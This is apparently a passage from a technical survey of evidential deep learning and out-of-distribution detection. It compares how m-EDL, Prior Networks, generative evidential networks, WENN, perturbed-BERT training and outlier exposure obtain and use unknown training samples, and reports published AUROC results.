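A simple way to use unknown samples is to give them their own class. In an ordinary classifier, this class needs an extra output with its own logit, and the network labels an input as unknown only if the input activates that output. In *Learning and predicting the unknown class using evidential deep learning*, Nagahama (2023) proposes modified EDL (m-EDL), which uses no separate evidence for the unknown class. The beliefs in the known classes and the vacuity sum to one, so m-EDL treats the vacuity as the probability that the input belongs to a collective unknown class.

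In the ten-class example with evidence of 40 for one class, the belief in that class is 0.8 and the probability of "unknown" is 0.2. The network can simply output the most probable of the eleven answers. Nagahama objects that the original method's accuracy depends on a threshold the user must set, and that the method cannot learn from unknown samples in the training data.

Gao and colleagues give the m-EDL loss for an unknown sample as ln S − ln(K + 1). Since K + 1 is constant, the network can reduce this loss only by lowering S. The loss differs only by a constant from −ln u, the logarithmic reward in the table above. m-EDL therefore rewards vacuity, and its push does not fade when the network is confidently wrong.

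If a network trains the beliefs and the vacuity as K + 1 ordinary probabilities with a logarithmic loss, the best value for the vacuity is 1 − w, where w is the probability that the input is known rather than auxiliary. An input equally likely to be either then gets a vacuity of 0.5, whereas a Prior Network with β = 100 gives it 0.17. This vacuity is much easier to interpret, but it is a probability only with respect to the mixture of known and auxiliary samples in training. Doubling the auxiliary samples would raise it for every input in the overlap, and the proportion of unknown inputs in use may be very different from the proportion of auxiliary samples in training.

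This reading of vacuity also requires more evidence on inputs from the known classes. To assign a 1% chance that an input is unknown, a ten-class network needs S = 1,000, however few examples it has seen, so evidence no longer behaves like a count of similar observations.

### Targets other than the flat distribution

An input that should have little evidence need not have a flat target distribution. Malinin and Gales used a different target for adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier choose the wrong label. Such an image still shows its original subject, so the network should label it correctly but flag it as abnormal. They trained a Prior Network with β = 100 for natural images and β = 1 for adversarial ones. With ten classes, the adversarial target is 2 for the true class and 1 for each of the others. The true class is then the most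 probable, at 0.18, while the vacuity is 0.91.

They tested the network against attacks designed to change the predicted label without changing the uncertainty. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that both changed the label and escaped detection was 0.25, at a threshold where the detector missed attacks as often as it flagged natural images. For the other defences it was 0.5, the maximum. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller. The experiment covers only attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, but it shows how freely one can choose the output for each kind of input when training with reverse KL.

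Nandy and colleagues object to using a flat target for ordinary unknown inputs. They argue that reverse KL also produces a rather flat distribution for ambiguous known inputs, which can make the two kinds of input hard to tell apart. They illustrate this with two distributions of the same total concentration, (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) and (34, 34, 34). The mutual information is 0.0008 for the first and 0.0097 for the second, about twelve times as much.

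The example exaggerates the problem. Reverse KL's target for the wrong classes is 1, not 0.01. Mutual information is nearly the same for its target outputs, (101, 1, 1) and (51, 51, 1), at about a thirtieth of the flat distribution's value. An ideal network could therefore easily separate ambiguous from unknown inputs.

In real networks, Nandy and colleagues found that S tended to be lower for known images that the network misclassified. When used to detect these errors, S had an AUROC of 0.887 on CIFAR-10 and 0.731 on CIFAR-100. This may be partly because misclassified images are often unusual examples of their class and resemble auxiliary images more closely than correctly classified ones do, which lowers w in the density-ratio formula.

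Their remedy is to move unknown inputs past the flat distribution to concentration parameters well below 1, such as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The density then gathers at the corners and edges of the triangle, which represents an input that has a clear label when it is uncertain which label is correct. Mutual information is 0.84 here, compared with 0.10 for (3, 3, 3) and 0.03 for (10, 10, 10). They call the larger distance from known inputs a representation gap. Forward KL accidentally produced the same kind of shape for ambiguous known inputs, so the method works only if the outputs for known inputs stay away from it.

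Changing the target in the reverse-KL loss from 1 to 0.1 did not achieve this. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it lowered AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.838 to 0.804. The network produced some parameters above 1 and some below for the same kind of input. The loss is still lowest at the intended target, so the difficulty seems to be reaching it during training.

Nandy and colleagues therefore replaced the KL divergence with two separate terms, one for the proportions between the classes and one for the overall level of the logits. With p the softmax probabilities and σ the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, the losses for a known and an unknown input are

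$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{known}} = -\ln p_y - \frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{K}\sum_k \sigma(z_k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k - \frac{\lambda_{\text{out}}}{K}\sum_k \sigma(z_k)$$

For unknown inputs, the first term makes the classes equally probable. A negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ makes the second term penalise high logits, which drives them all below zero and every $\exp(z_k)$ below 1. For known inputs, a positive $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ raises the logits. The sigmoid is nearly flat beyond about ±5, so its gradient becomes small once the logits are clearly positive or negative. Replacing the sigmoid with $\exp(z_k)$ would let the network lower the loss without limit by raising the logits, and in practice such training failed.

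The following results use CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the auxiliary data. The plain network and outlier exposure use the maximum probability as the score, and the other methods use mutual information.

| Training | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no auxiliary data | 0.688 | 0.725 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.895 | 0.922 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 0.838 | 0.893 |
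| Separate terms, λ_out positive | 0.922 | 0.950 |
| Separate terms, λ_out zero | 0.936 | 0.959 |
| Separate terms, λ_out negative | 0.945 | 0.965 |
| Separate terms, λ_out negative, λ_in zero | 0.911 | 0.938 |

The negative setting did best, as Nandy and colleagues intended, but most of the improvement over reverse KL came from replacing the KL loss. With $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ at zero, nothing pushes unknown inputs below the flat distribution, and AUROC was already within 0.01 of the best result. On TinyImageNet, replacing the loss gained about ten times as much as the new target did. Reverse KL also did worse than outlier exposure here, although the two were level with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The sharp target in reverse KL may be the problem, because with a hundred classes and β = 100, even a perfect match gives the true class an expected probability of about 0.5, which R-EDL was designed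 to avoid.

Reverse KL also made the CIFAR-100 network's misclassified images harder to detect. With maximum probability as the score, the AUROC for detecting them was 0.868 for the plain network, 0.793 with reverse KL and 0.864 with Nandy and colleagues' loss.

The representation gap makes the outputs harder to interpret. An output of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has S = 0.3, so its vacuity K/S is 10, and a vacuity above 1 has no meaning in subjective logic. Subtracting 1 from each α would give negative evidence. S and mutual information still work as scores, but differential entropy does not, because it is low both for very sharp outputs on known classes and for outputs on unknown samples. On TinyImageNet, its AUROC was 0.381 for the CIFAR-100 network and 0.060 for the CIFAR-10 network. Differential entropy had worked best for the 2018 Prior Network, but a user who kept it here would tend to accept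 unfamiliar images and reject familiar ones.

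## Where the unknown training samples come from

Penalising evidence on unknown samples requires having such samples, but nobody can sample from all inputs outside the known classes, because those inputs include kinds that nobody has thought of. In 2018, Malinin and Gales named two substitutes: a different real dataset, or artificial points that a generative model places on the boundary of the known data.

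A network cannot be trained on every possible input. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) explains why using Bayesian statistics, where a prior often has the same effect as extra training data. In a Gaussian model, for example, a prior on the mean acts like a few additional observations. A prior that required high uncertainty wherever a network has no data would amount to adding examples at every possible input, of which there are infinitely many. The paper instead generates a limited number of points outside the data, trains the network towards the prior there, and relies on the effect spreading to other inputs. This compromise is common, although the paper applies it to regression and generative models rather than evidential classifiers.

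### Real datasets

The simplest source of unknown samples is a second dataset. At each training step, the network receives one batch of known inputs and one batch of auxiliary inputs, with a different loss for each. This roughly doubles the computation but needs no extra network. The hard part is choosing the dataset and removing the known classes from it.

A poor choice of auxiliary data can make detection worse than using none. In their 2019 experiments, Malinin and Gales trained a Prior Network on CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet as the auxiliary data. They compared its AUROC with that of an ensemble of five ordinary networks that saw no auxiliary images.

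| Unfamiliar images | Ensemble | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | 0.578 |

Malinin and Gales blame the CIFAR-10 result on the classifier's limited accuracy and on auxiliary data that did not contrast well with the known data. The origin of the images may also have contributed. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of small web images, while TinyImageNet and LSUN were resized differently. A network could separate TinyImageNet from CIFAR-100 partly by traces of that resizing, which would also help it detect LSUN but not CIFAR-10. Auxiliary images should therefore match the known ones as closely as possible in size, format and source, so that only their content differs.

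The unknown samples should also be varied. The two-class experiment by Nandy and colleagues suggested that a network can rely on narrow cues when the auxiliary set is narrow.

Cleaning is straightforward if the auxiliary data has labels, since one can drop every class that matches a known one. Matching classes may have different names, however. TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 both have classes for lions and mushrooms, but TinyImageNet has "school bus" where CIFAR-100 has "bus". Without labels, one could run a trained classifier over the auxiliary data and discard whatever it confidently assigns to a known class. But this would also discard the unknown images that the classifier confidently mislabels, which are the most useful ones for training.

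Under the density-ratio formula for Prior Networks, known classes among the auxiliary samples do more harm when the overlap is concentrated in one class than when the same amount is spread over all of them. With ten equally common known classes, a target strength β of 100 and equal weight for known and auxiliary samples, the ideal evidence for a clear known input is close to 100. If a tenth of the auxiliary samples show known classes in their usual proportions, it falls only to 91. If that tenth consists entirely of trucks, and trucks are a known class, the evidence for a typical truck falls to 50, because such an image is now as likely to be auxiliary as known.

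Splitting a single labelled dataset avoids most of these problems. Zhao and colleagues did this by using CIFAR-10's ships and trucks as auxiliary classes. All the images have the same source and format, and the labels distinguish the auxiliary images from the known ones. However, the classifier cannot learn to recognise the auxiliary classes, and a few classes offer little variety. Many applications have no suitable second dataset, which Gao and colleagues give as the main reason for generating samples instead.

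### Shells around the known data

Generated samples usually lie close to the known data. A network that has learned to assign little evidence just outside the known region is expected to do the same further out. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018) states this as a hypothesis. It generates samples by adding random noise to training inputs and trains the network to output high uncertainty at the noisy points.

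In two dimensions, one can surround the data completely, as Malinin and Gales did with the thin shell of auxiliary points in their comparison of forward and reverse KL divergence. The distance of the shell matters, and a one-dimensional version shows how. Suppose known inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the auxiliary samples follow the same distribution shifted to the right by d, and the other half are shifted to the left by d. The ratio of auxiliary to known density at x is then

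$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = e^{-d^2/2}\cosh(dx)$$

For a ten-class Prior Network with β = 100 and γ = 1, this gives the following ideal vacuities.

| Distance d | Centre of the known data, x = 0 | Edge, x = 2 | Outside, x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

At a distance of 1, the auxiliary samples overlap heavily with the known data. The loss cuts the evidence from 100 to 62 at the centre and by 70% at the edge, and the point at 4 gets a vacuity of only 0.64. At a distance of 10, known inputs keep all their evidence, but so does the point at 4, where known inputs are about 3,000 times rarer than at the centre. This happens because the auxiliary samples are so far away that an input at 4 is still much more likely to be known than auxiliary. A real network would have even less data to go on, because it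 would see almost no training inputs of either kind between about 3 and 7 and could put the boundary anywhere in that gap. The middle distance gives nearly the right output at all three points.

Surrounding the known data with samples becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. The number of regions around the data doubles with each dimension, from two sides in one dimension to four quadrants in two. Placing one sample in every region would take about 10^15 samples in 50 dimensions and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Most regions will therefore contain no samples, and detection there depends on how the network generalises. In Zhao and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the effect of the auxiliary points spread beyond the points themselves, as the hypothesis requires, but did not reach the opposite side of the known data.

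### Generative evidential networks

Random pixel noise is a poor way to produce near-boundary images, since most of it looks like static over the original picture. Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, instead alter a compressed version of each training image. Their generative evidential network is the method that Davies and colleagues tested as EDL-GEN. It makes its samples in four steps:

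1. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each image x into a short list of numbers z, called its latent representation, and to reconstruct the image from it. Images with similar content tend to have similar representations.
2. A small network G reads z and outputs a variance for each of its 50 numbers. The method draws Gaussian noise ε with those variances and adds it to z.
3. The decoder half of the VAE turns z + ε into a new image x̄.
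4. Two discriminators, which are classifiers that distinguish real examples from generated ones, judge the result. One looks at the latent representation and the other at the image.

The network G learns how much noise to add by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln D_{\text{latent}}(z+\varepsilon) + \ln\left(1 - D_{\text{image}}(\bar{x})\right)\right]$$

where each D is the discriminator's estimated probability that its input is real. The first term rises when the altered representation passes for a real one, which keeps the noise small. The second rises when the image is recognisably artificial, which keeps the noise from being too small. The two terms are meant to settle the distance trade-off automatically. Sensoy and colleagues point out that earlier methods left the amount of perturbation to the researcher. Their method also starts from every training image separately, which prevents mode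 collapse, a common failure in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image.

Blur alone might satisfy the second term. VAEs tend to reconstruct photographs blurrily, and the image discriminator compares the generated images with the originals, not with their reconstructions. It could therefore recognise a generated image by its blur even if the noise had hardly changed the content. The classifier would then learn to assign little evidence to blurred images of cats rather than to images of animals that are not quite cats. This is less of a concern for handwritten digits, which VAEs reconstruct well.

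The classifier has one output per class, and its evidence $e_k$ is the exponential of that output. In terms of evidence, the main loss is

$$\sum_k \left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{class } k}\left[\ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{e_k}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[\ln(1 + e_k)\right]\right)$$

This is the ordinary loss for distinguishing class k from the generated images, and it is lowest when $e_k$ equals the density of class k divided by the density of generated images. An image that is 100 times as likely under the class as under the generator gets evidence of 100. An image that is equally likely under both gets evidence of 1, which gives a vacuity of 0.91 in a ten-class network if the other classes have no evidence. The loss does not compare the classes with one another, so Sensoy and colleagues add a KL penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Its weight is the expected probability of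 an error, so the penalty has little effect on images that the network classifies confidently and correctly.

A density ratio has no upper limit, and the generator is trained to produce images that a discriminator can easily tell from real ones. The ideal evidence for a real image may therefore be enormous even if the training set contains few similar images, so the amount of evidence depends on the generator as well as the data.

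Sensoy and colleagues repeated the digit and CIFAR-10 experiments from the original EDL paper, comparing their network with the original EDL, an ordinary network, dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. Their network, trained with generated samples, was as accurate as the original EDL on both datasets. Its predictions on unfamiliar images had higher entropy than those of any other method tested.

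They also trained on the first five classes of each dataset and tested detection on a mix of those classes and the last five, which they treated as unfamiliar. With entropy as the score, the AUROC was 0.965 for digits and 0.775 for CIFAR-10. An earlier method that generates boundary images directly, without a latent space, scored 0.966 on digits, so the more elaborate generator had no advantage there. On CIFAR-10, the new method was the best of those tested, but 0.775 is modest, perhaps partly because entropy is also high for misclassified familiar images, which made up 17% of the familiar test images.

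No ablation removes only the generated images. The closest comparison is the original EDL, but it also uses a different loss, so the gain in entropy could come from either change.

### WENN

Hu and colleagues argue that samples far from the boundary matter as much as those near it. Their method, WENN, gets both from a single generator by using the images the generator produces throughout its training.

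The generator is part of a Wasserstein GAN. It turns random numbers into images, while a second network, the critic, learns to give real images higher scores than generated ones. The gap between the average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. At first the generated images are close to noise and the distance is large. The distance shrinks as the images approach the known data.

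WENN starts with an evidential classifier already trained on the known classes. Each round of joint training then updates the critic twice, the generator once and the classifier once. The classifier lowers its ordinary loss on a batch of known images and raises its vacuity on a batch of generated ones. The generated images start far from the known ones and get closer over many rounds. Training stops when the distance levels off, because the classifier might otherwise forget what it learned from the early, distant images.

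An ordinary GAN would eventually produce convincing images of the known classes, and penalising evidence on those would damage the classifier. To prevent this, the generator's objective also rewards images to which the classifier gives high vacuity. This steers the generator away from the known classes, but also away from unknown images on which the classifier is wrongly confident, which are the images an adversarial generator would be trained to produce. The reward's weight is only 0.1 and the critic has the opposite effect, so it is hard to predict how far the two cancel out.

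Hu and colleagues trained most methods with the same architecture, ResNet-20, and compared their AUROC on several datasets. FashionMNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing, and notMNIST contains small grey pictures of letters. Outlier exposure, the softmax method that trains on real auxiliary images, took them from a collection of 80 million small photographs. The original EDL and the generative network used entropy as the score, and WENN used vacuity.

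| Known data | Unfamiliar data | Softmax | Original EDL | Generative network | Outlier exposure | WENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.840 | 0.860 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.889 | 0.786 | 0.854 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 0.888 | 0.644 | 0.980 | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 0.938 | 0.846 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
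| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.936 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.952 | 0.529 | 0.502 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The generative network did better than the original EDL on the three sets of real images that Hu and colleagues paired with CIFAR-10, with the largest improvement on classrooms. It did slightly worse than the original EDL on random pixels, as one would expect if training on nearby samples does little to help a network recognize distant inputs. It also did worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

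WENN's results are hard to accept at face value. It scored 0.995 on CIFAR-100, higher than the 2018 Prior Network's 0.958, even though the Prior Network trained on CIFAR-100 images and WENN used only generated unknown samples. Some of the baselines also look weak. Outlier exposure did no better than softmax on CIFAR-100, and both the original EDL and the generative network performed at chance when SVHN was the known data, while softmax reached 0.952. Hu and colleagues also chose WENN's settings partly by its OOD-detection performance, so unfamiliar data influenced the training indirectly. An independent replication with settings chosen on known data alone would be a much better test.

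As with the generative network, no ablation isolates the effect of the generated images, but one comparison separates the effect of training from that of the score. When scored by entropy instead of vacuity, WENN still had an AUROC of 0.986 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.750 for the original EDL scored the same way. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from training. The generated images are the most obvious cause, though WENN also leaves out the KL penalty.

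The claim that distant samples matter as much as nearby ones has less support. Hu and colleagues cite the weakness of ACET, an earlier method that trains on adversarial examples, as evidence that close samples have a limited effect. Yet ACET scored 1.000 on random pixels, the most distant test, and 0.852 on CIFAR-100, the nearest. Training WENN on only the early or only the late images would have tested the claim directly.

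WENN separated the two kinds of uncertainty better than its predecessors. With five CIFAR-10 classes as the known data, the original EDL and the generative network assigned about as much entropy to misclassified known images as to unfamiliar ones. WENN assigned high vacuity to unfamiliar images and very low vacuity to known ones, even those it misclassified, which had high dissonance instead.

### Auxiliary sentences and perturbed text

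Neither image generator works directly on text, because words are discrete, with nothing halfway between two of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (Hu and Khan, 2021) combines real auxiliary sentences with artificial samples made from the known inputs. Hu and Khan report that random strings of words did not help, perhaps because they contain no meaningful features for the network to learn from.

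The real sentences come from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Hu and Khan make the artificial samples from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a network. They first shift each number in a known input's embedding by a random amount between −δ and δ. They then compute how the classification loss changes with each number and move that number by δ in the direction that raises the loss. Finally, they adjust the result so that its largest difference from the original is exactly δ. If δ is large enough, the new point should lie off the manifold, the region where the embeddings of real text are found.

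The loss rewards vacuity on the auxiliary sentences and the artificial samples, and slightly penalises it on known inputs. Training needs no generator, but each step takes roughly four times the computation of known-class training because it needs one pass for the known inputs, one for the auxiliary sentences and two for the artificial samples (one to find the direction and one to train on the result).

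Hu and Khan applied the method to BERT, a pretrained language model, with three sets of known data: news posts in 20 categories (20 Newsgroups), questions in 50 categories (TREC) and film reviews with positive or negative labels (SST). They tested each classifier on five unfamiliar collections: short sentences from SNLI, IMDB film reviews, image captions, news text and restaurant reviews. Their paper includes a full ablation, which the two image papers do not. The table gives the average AUROC over the five collections. It includes outlier exposure, trained on the same Wikipedia sentences, for comparison.

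| Training | 20 Newsgroups | TREC | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, no unknown samples | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.690 |
| With Wikipedia sentences | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.878 |
| With perturbed inputs | 0.953 | 0.827 | 0.895 |
| With both | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.919 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.986 | 0.953 | 0.867 |

The Wikipedia sentences account for most of the improvement on the first two datasets, and adding perturbed inputs to them changed the average by less than 0.01. On SST, the perturbed inputs alone did slightly better than the sentences alone, and combining them worked best. The evidential network also beat outlier exposure by 0.005 to 0.042 with the same auxiliary sentences, so the evidential loss also helped, though much less than the sentences did.

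Results varied widely between collections. With TREC as the known data, perturbed inputs alone raised AUROC on news text from 0.475 to 0.913 but lowered it on image captions from 0.910 to 0.592. Adding the Wikipedia sentences raised AUROC on the captions to 1.000. With SST, perturbed inputs helped most against IMDB, where adding them to the Wikipedia sentences raised AUROC from 0.795 to 0.977.

The IMDB result is the main evidence that perturbed inputs help with near-OOD text, but it depends on a questionable definition of "unfamiliar". IMDB reviews are also film reviews with positive or negative opinions, so the known labels apply to them. A detector that rejects them is recognising a different style or length, and a user might prefer the classifier to label them. The restaurant reviews are a better example because their subject is new, although they can also be positive or negative. On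 these reviews, the combination raised AUROC from 0.907 to 0.970.

Perturbation seems to work only if the network already has rich features. Hu and Khan found no significant benefit from it in GRUs, small recurrent networks without BERT's pretraining. They relate this to an earlier finding that a network trained on CIFAR-10 images produces more useful adversarial samples than one trained on SVHN, which contains only house numbers. Training on the Wikipedia sentences did help GRUs, raising the average AUROC on SST from 0.496 to 0.930, compared with 0.892 for outlier exposure.

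Hu and Khan also varied δ and found the distance trade-off, with 0.01 working best in all their experiments. A smaller δ can place the samples so close to real text that training lowers the network's confidence on known inputs, while a larger δ placed them too far away to have much effect. Held-out known data can be used to detect the first problem, because the vacuity of known inputs rises, but not the second, because samples that are too distant leave the outputs for known inputs unchanged.

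## When training with unknown samples fails on new unknowns

A penalty on auxiliary samples controls a network's evidence only where those samples or known inputs occur. In the density-ratio formula for Prior Networks, the total evidence depends on w, the probability that an input is known rather than auxiliary, and w is undefined where neither kind of input occurs. Whether a network that learns to give low evidence to one set of unknowns also does so for others therefore depends on the features it learns.

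### Covering the whole input space

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) describe the same gap for an ordinary two-class classifier and suggest auxiliary data that could, in principle, include any input. Images of uniformly random pixels meet that condition. Every possible image is equally likely among them, so an ideal classifier that separates them from known images ranks inputs by the density of the known data. But in practice these images look like static, and a network can tell static from photographs without learning what the photographs show. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore doubt that such a classifier would detect photographs of new classes.

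Charpentier and colleagues trained a Prior Network, an evidential model, on handwritten digits with the reverse KL loss, using uniform noise as the unknown samples. They gave its last hidden layer only two dimensions so that they could plot the uncertainty across the whole feature space. The network grew more confident with distance from the digits. Uniform noise is a poor auxiliary set, though, and a better one might generalise well enough to be useful.

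### Outlier exposure

Most of the evidence on this point comes from outlier exposure, the softmax method that earlier sections used as a baseline. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\ln p_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k\right]$$

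The second term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. Hendrycks and colleagues took classifiers already trained on known images and trained most of them for ten more epochs with this loss and λ = 0.5. For small images, the auxiliary data came from a collection of 80 million web photographs. For TinyImageNet and Places365 (photographs of scenes), it came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability, averaged over the unfamiliar test sets.

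| Known data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 | 0.665 | 0.906 |

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the auxiliary data need not resemble the unknowns that the classifier is later given. For example, training with natural photographs made a house-number classifier better at detecting emojis, raising its AUROC from 0.964 to 0.998. This is a fairly easy case, since almost nothing looks like a house number. A more convincing example is the CIFAR-10 classifier, whose AUROC on images with random two-valued pixels rose from 0.799 to 0.998, although its auxiliary images were photographs.

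These results bear on evidential classifiers because the same ratio governs both. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the best possible output under outlier exposure:

$$p_k = w\,\eta_k + \frac{1-w}{K}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the true probability of class k for a known input at that point. The quantity w is the same as in a Prior Network, with λ in place of γ, and is undefined in the same places.

The two methods use w differently when they score an input. With ten classes, a known image that could equally well belong to either of two classes has a maximum probability of 0.5, even at w = 1. An image with an obvious label and w = 0.44 has about the same maximum probability, although it is more likely to be auxiliary than known. The ideal vacuity depends only on w, so a Prior Network with β = 100 would give these images vacuities of 0.09 and 0.19. Depending only on w is an advantage if the auxiliary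 data is representative. If it isn't, a score that also reflects how hard the image is to label can help, because it doesn't rely entirely on w. Bitterwolf and colleagues make this point about a similar score, which they describe as less dependent on the choice of auxiliary data.

### Overlap between auxiliary and test data

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) asked why outlier exposure does so well on standard tests. They compared methods from OOD detection and open-set recognition, two fields that had developed largely separately. OOD detection tests usually take unfamiliar images from a different dataset. Open-set recognition tests use new classes, often from the same dataset as the known ones, so the new images differ from the known ones mainly in what they show.

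They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six other datasets. For the open-set tests, they trained it on some of the classes in a dataset and tested it on others, or on classes from CIFAR-100. They ran outlier exposure with two auxiliary sets: 300,000 random images from the web collection that Hendrycks and colleagues used, and YFCC-15M, which has about 15 million photographs from Flickr. All figures are AUROC values for the maximum softmax probability, averaged over five runs.

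| Test | No auxiliary data | 300,000 web images | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD, average of six datasets | 0.934 | 0.986 | 0.975 |
| Textures | 0.914 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Places365 | 0.908 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.943 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.949 | 0.985 | 0.944 |
| Open-set, average of four tests | 0.889 | 0.932 | 0.875 |

The two auxiliary sets have nearly the same average across the six datasets, but their results on individual datasets differ. YFCC-15M worked better than the web images on textures and Places365, but gave no real benefit on iSUN or the resized LSUN images. On the open-set tests, training with YFCC-15M did slightly worse than training without auxiliary data.

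The effect of the web images also varied between datasets. Training with them raised AUROC from 0.938 to 0.993 when the known classes were four from CIFAR-10 and the new ones were ten from CIFAR-100, but AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.787 when both came from TinyImageNet. Wang and colleagues propose that outlier exposure works well when the auxiliary data overlaps with the test data. These results are consistent with that explanation, because the CIFAR photographs come from the same web collection as the auxiliary images and the TinyImageNet photographs do not.

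They measured the overlap in feature space. For each of the N images in an unfamiliar test set, they took the features from a pretrained network, scaled them to length one and found the m nearest auxiliary images. The distance between the two datasets is the average

$$\mathrm{Dist} = \frac{1}{mN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d(z_i, a_{ij})$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector of test image i and $a_{ij}$ that of its j-th nearest auxiliary image. A second measure, based on maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two sets of features as whole distributions. By both measures, detection got worse as the distance between auxiliary and test data increased.

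Wang and colleagues then moved to larger images and a larger network, ResNet-50. They tested ImageNet classifiers on new ImageNet classes, and classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft on new kinds of each. The auxiliary data was either YFCC-15M or Places. These figures use the largest logit as the score and are for the harder half of each test, where the new classes most resemble the known ones.

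| Known classes | No auxiliary data | Places | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 |
| Birds | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.703 |
| Cars | 0.822 | 0.787 | 0.713 |
| Aircraft | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.666 |

Outlier exposure made detection worse in seven of the eight comparisons, by as much as 0.16. Photographs of places may help a network recognise that an image shows no bird, but they contain little that would help it recognise a new species.

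The small-scale comparison is better evidence for the overlap explanation than the distance measurements, because only the auxiliary data changes. The distance measurements cover many test sets but only two auxiliary sets at each scale, and test sets far from the auxiliary data may also be harder for other reasons. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because training with photographs as the auxiliary data worked well on random pixels.

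Training with auxiliary images that closely resemble the known ones can instead worsen detection of far-OOD images. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, trained on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as auxiliary data. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC on near-OOD images from 0.833 to 0.845 but lowered it on far-OOD images from 0.901 to 0.882. The share of far-OOD images accepted as known at 95% recall barely changed, from 35.4% to 35.2%, so the drop in AUROC came mostly from other thresholds.

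Wang and colleagues tested only softmax networks, but the Prior Network that Malinin and Gales trained with TinyImageNet as auxiliary data followed a similar pattern, doing very well on LSUN and badly on CIFAR-10. It is rarely possible to avoid this problem by collecting samples of the unknowns that the system will meet. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant disease classification, treats training with a known and labelled OOD distribution as a rough upper bound on performance and describes this assumption as demanding in practice.

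### Diversity and difficulty

If the unknowns are not available in advance, a broad auxiliary set is the next best option. Hendrycks and colleagues found that breadth mattered more than size. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images made a negligible difference. But a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with images from ten CIFAR-100 classes had an average AUPR of 0.785, compared with 0.851 for thirty classes and 0.853 for fifty. Adding classes beyond that barely helped.

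Hendrycks and colleagues also report that CIFAR-10 was almost useless as auxiliary data for a CIFAR-100 classifier, but Nandy and colleagues found a large benefit from the same pairing. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Nandy and colleagues tested mainly on photographs, while Hendrycks and colleagues averaged over a wider range of tests that included artificial noise. Hendrycks and colleagues also added the auxiliary data only in a short final stage of training.

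Choosing harder auxiliary samples is less reliable than adding variety. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to outliers that were difficult for the network, detection improved on the hardest unknowns but got slightly worse on noise. Wan and colleagues used AUROC to compare ordinary outlier exposure with DAL, which searches for the worst possible outliers within a limited distance of the auxiliary data.

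| Known data | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Near-OOD, DAL | Far-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.960 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.882 | 0.886 |

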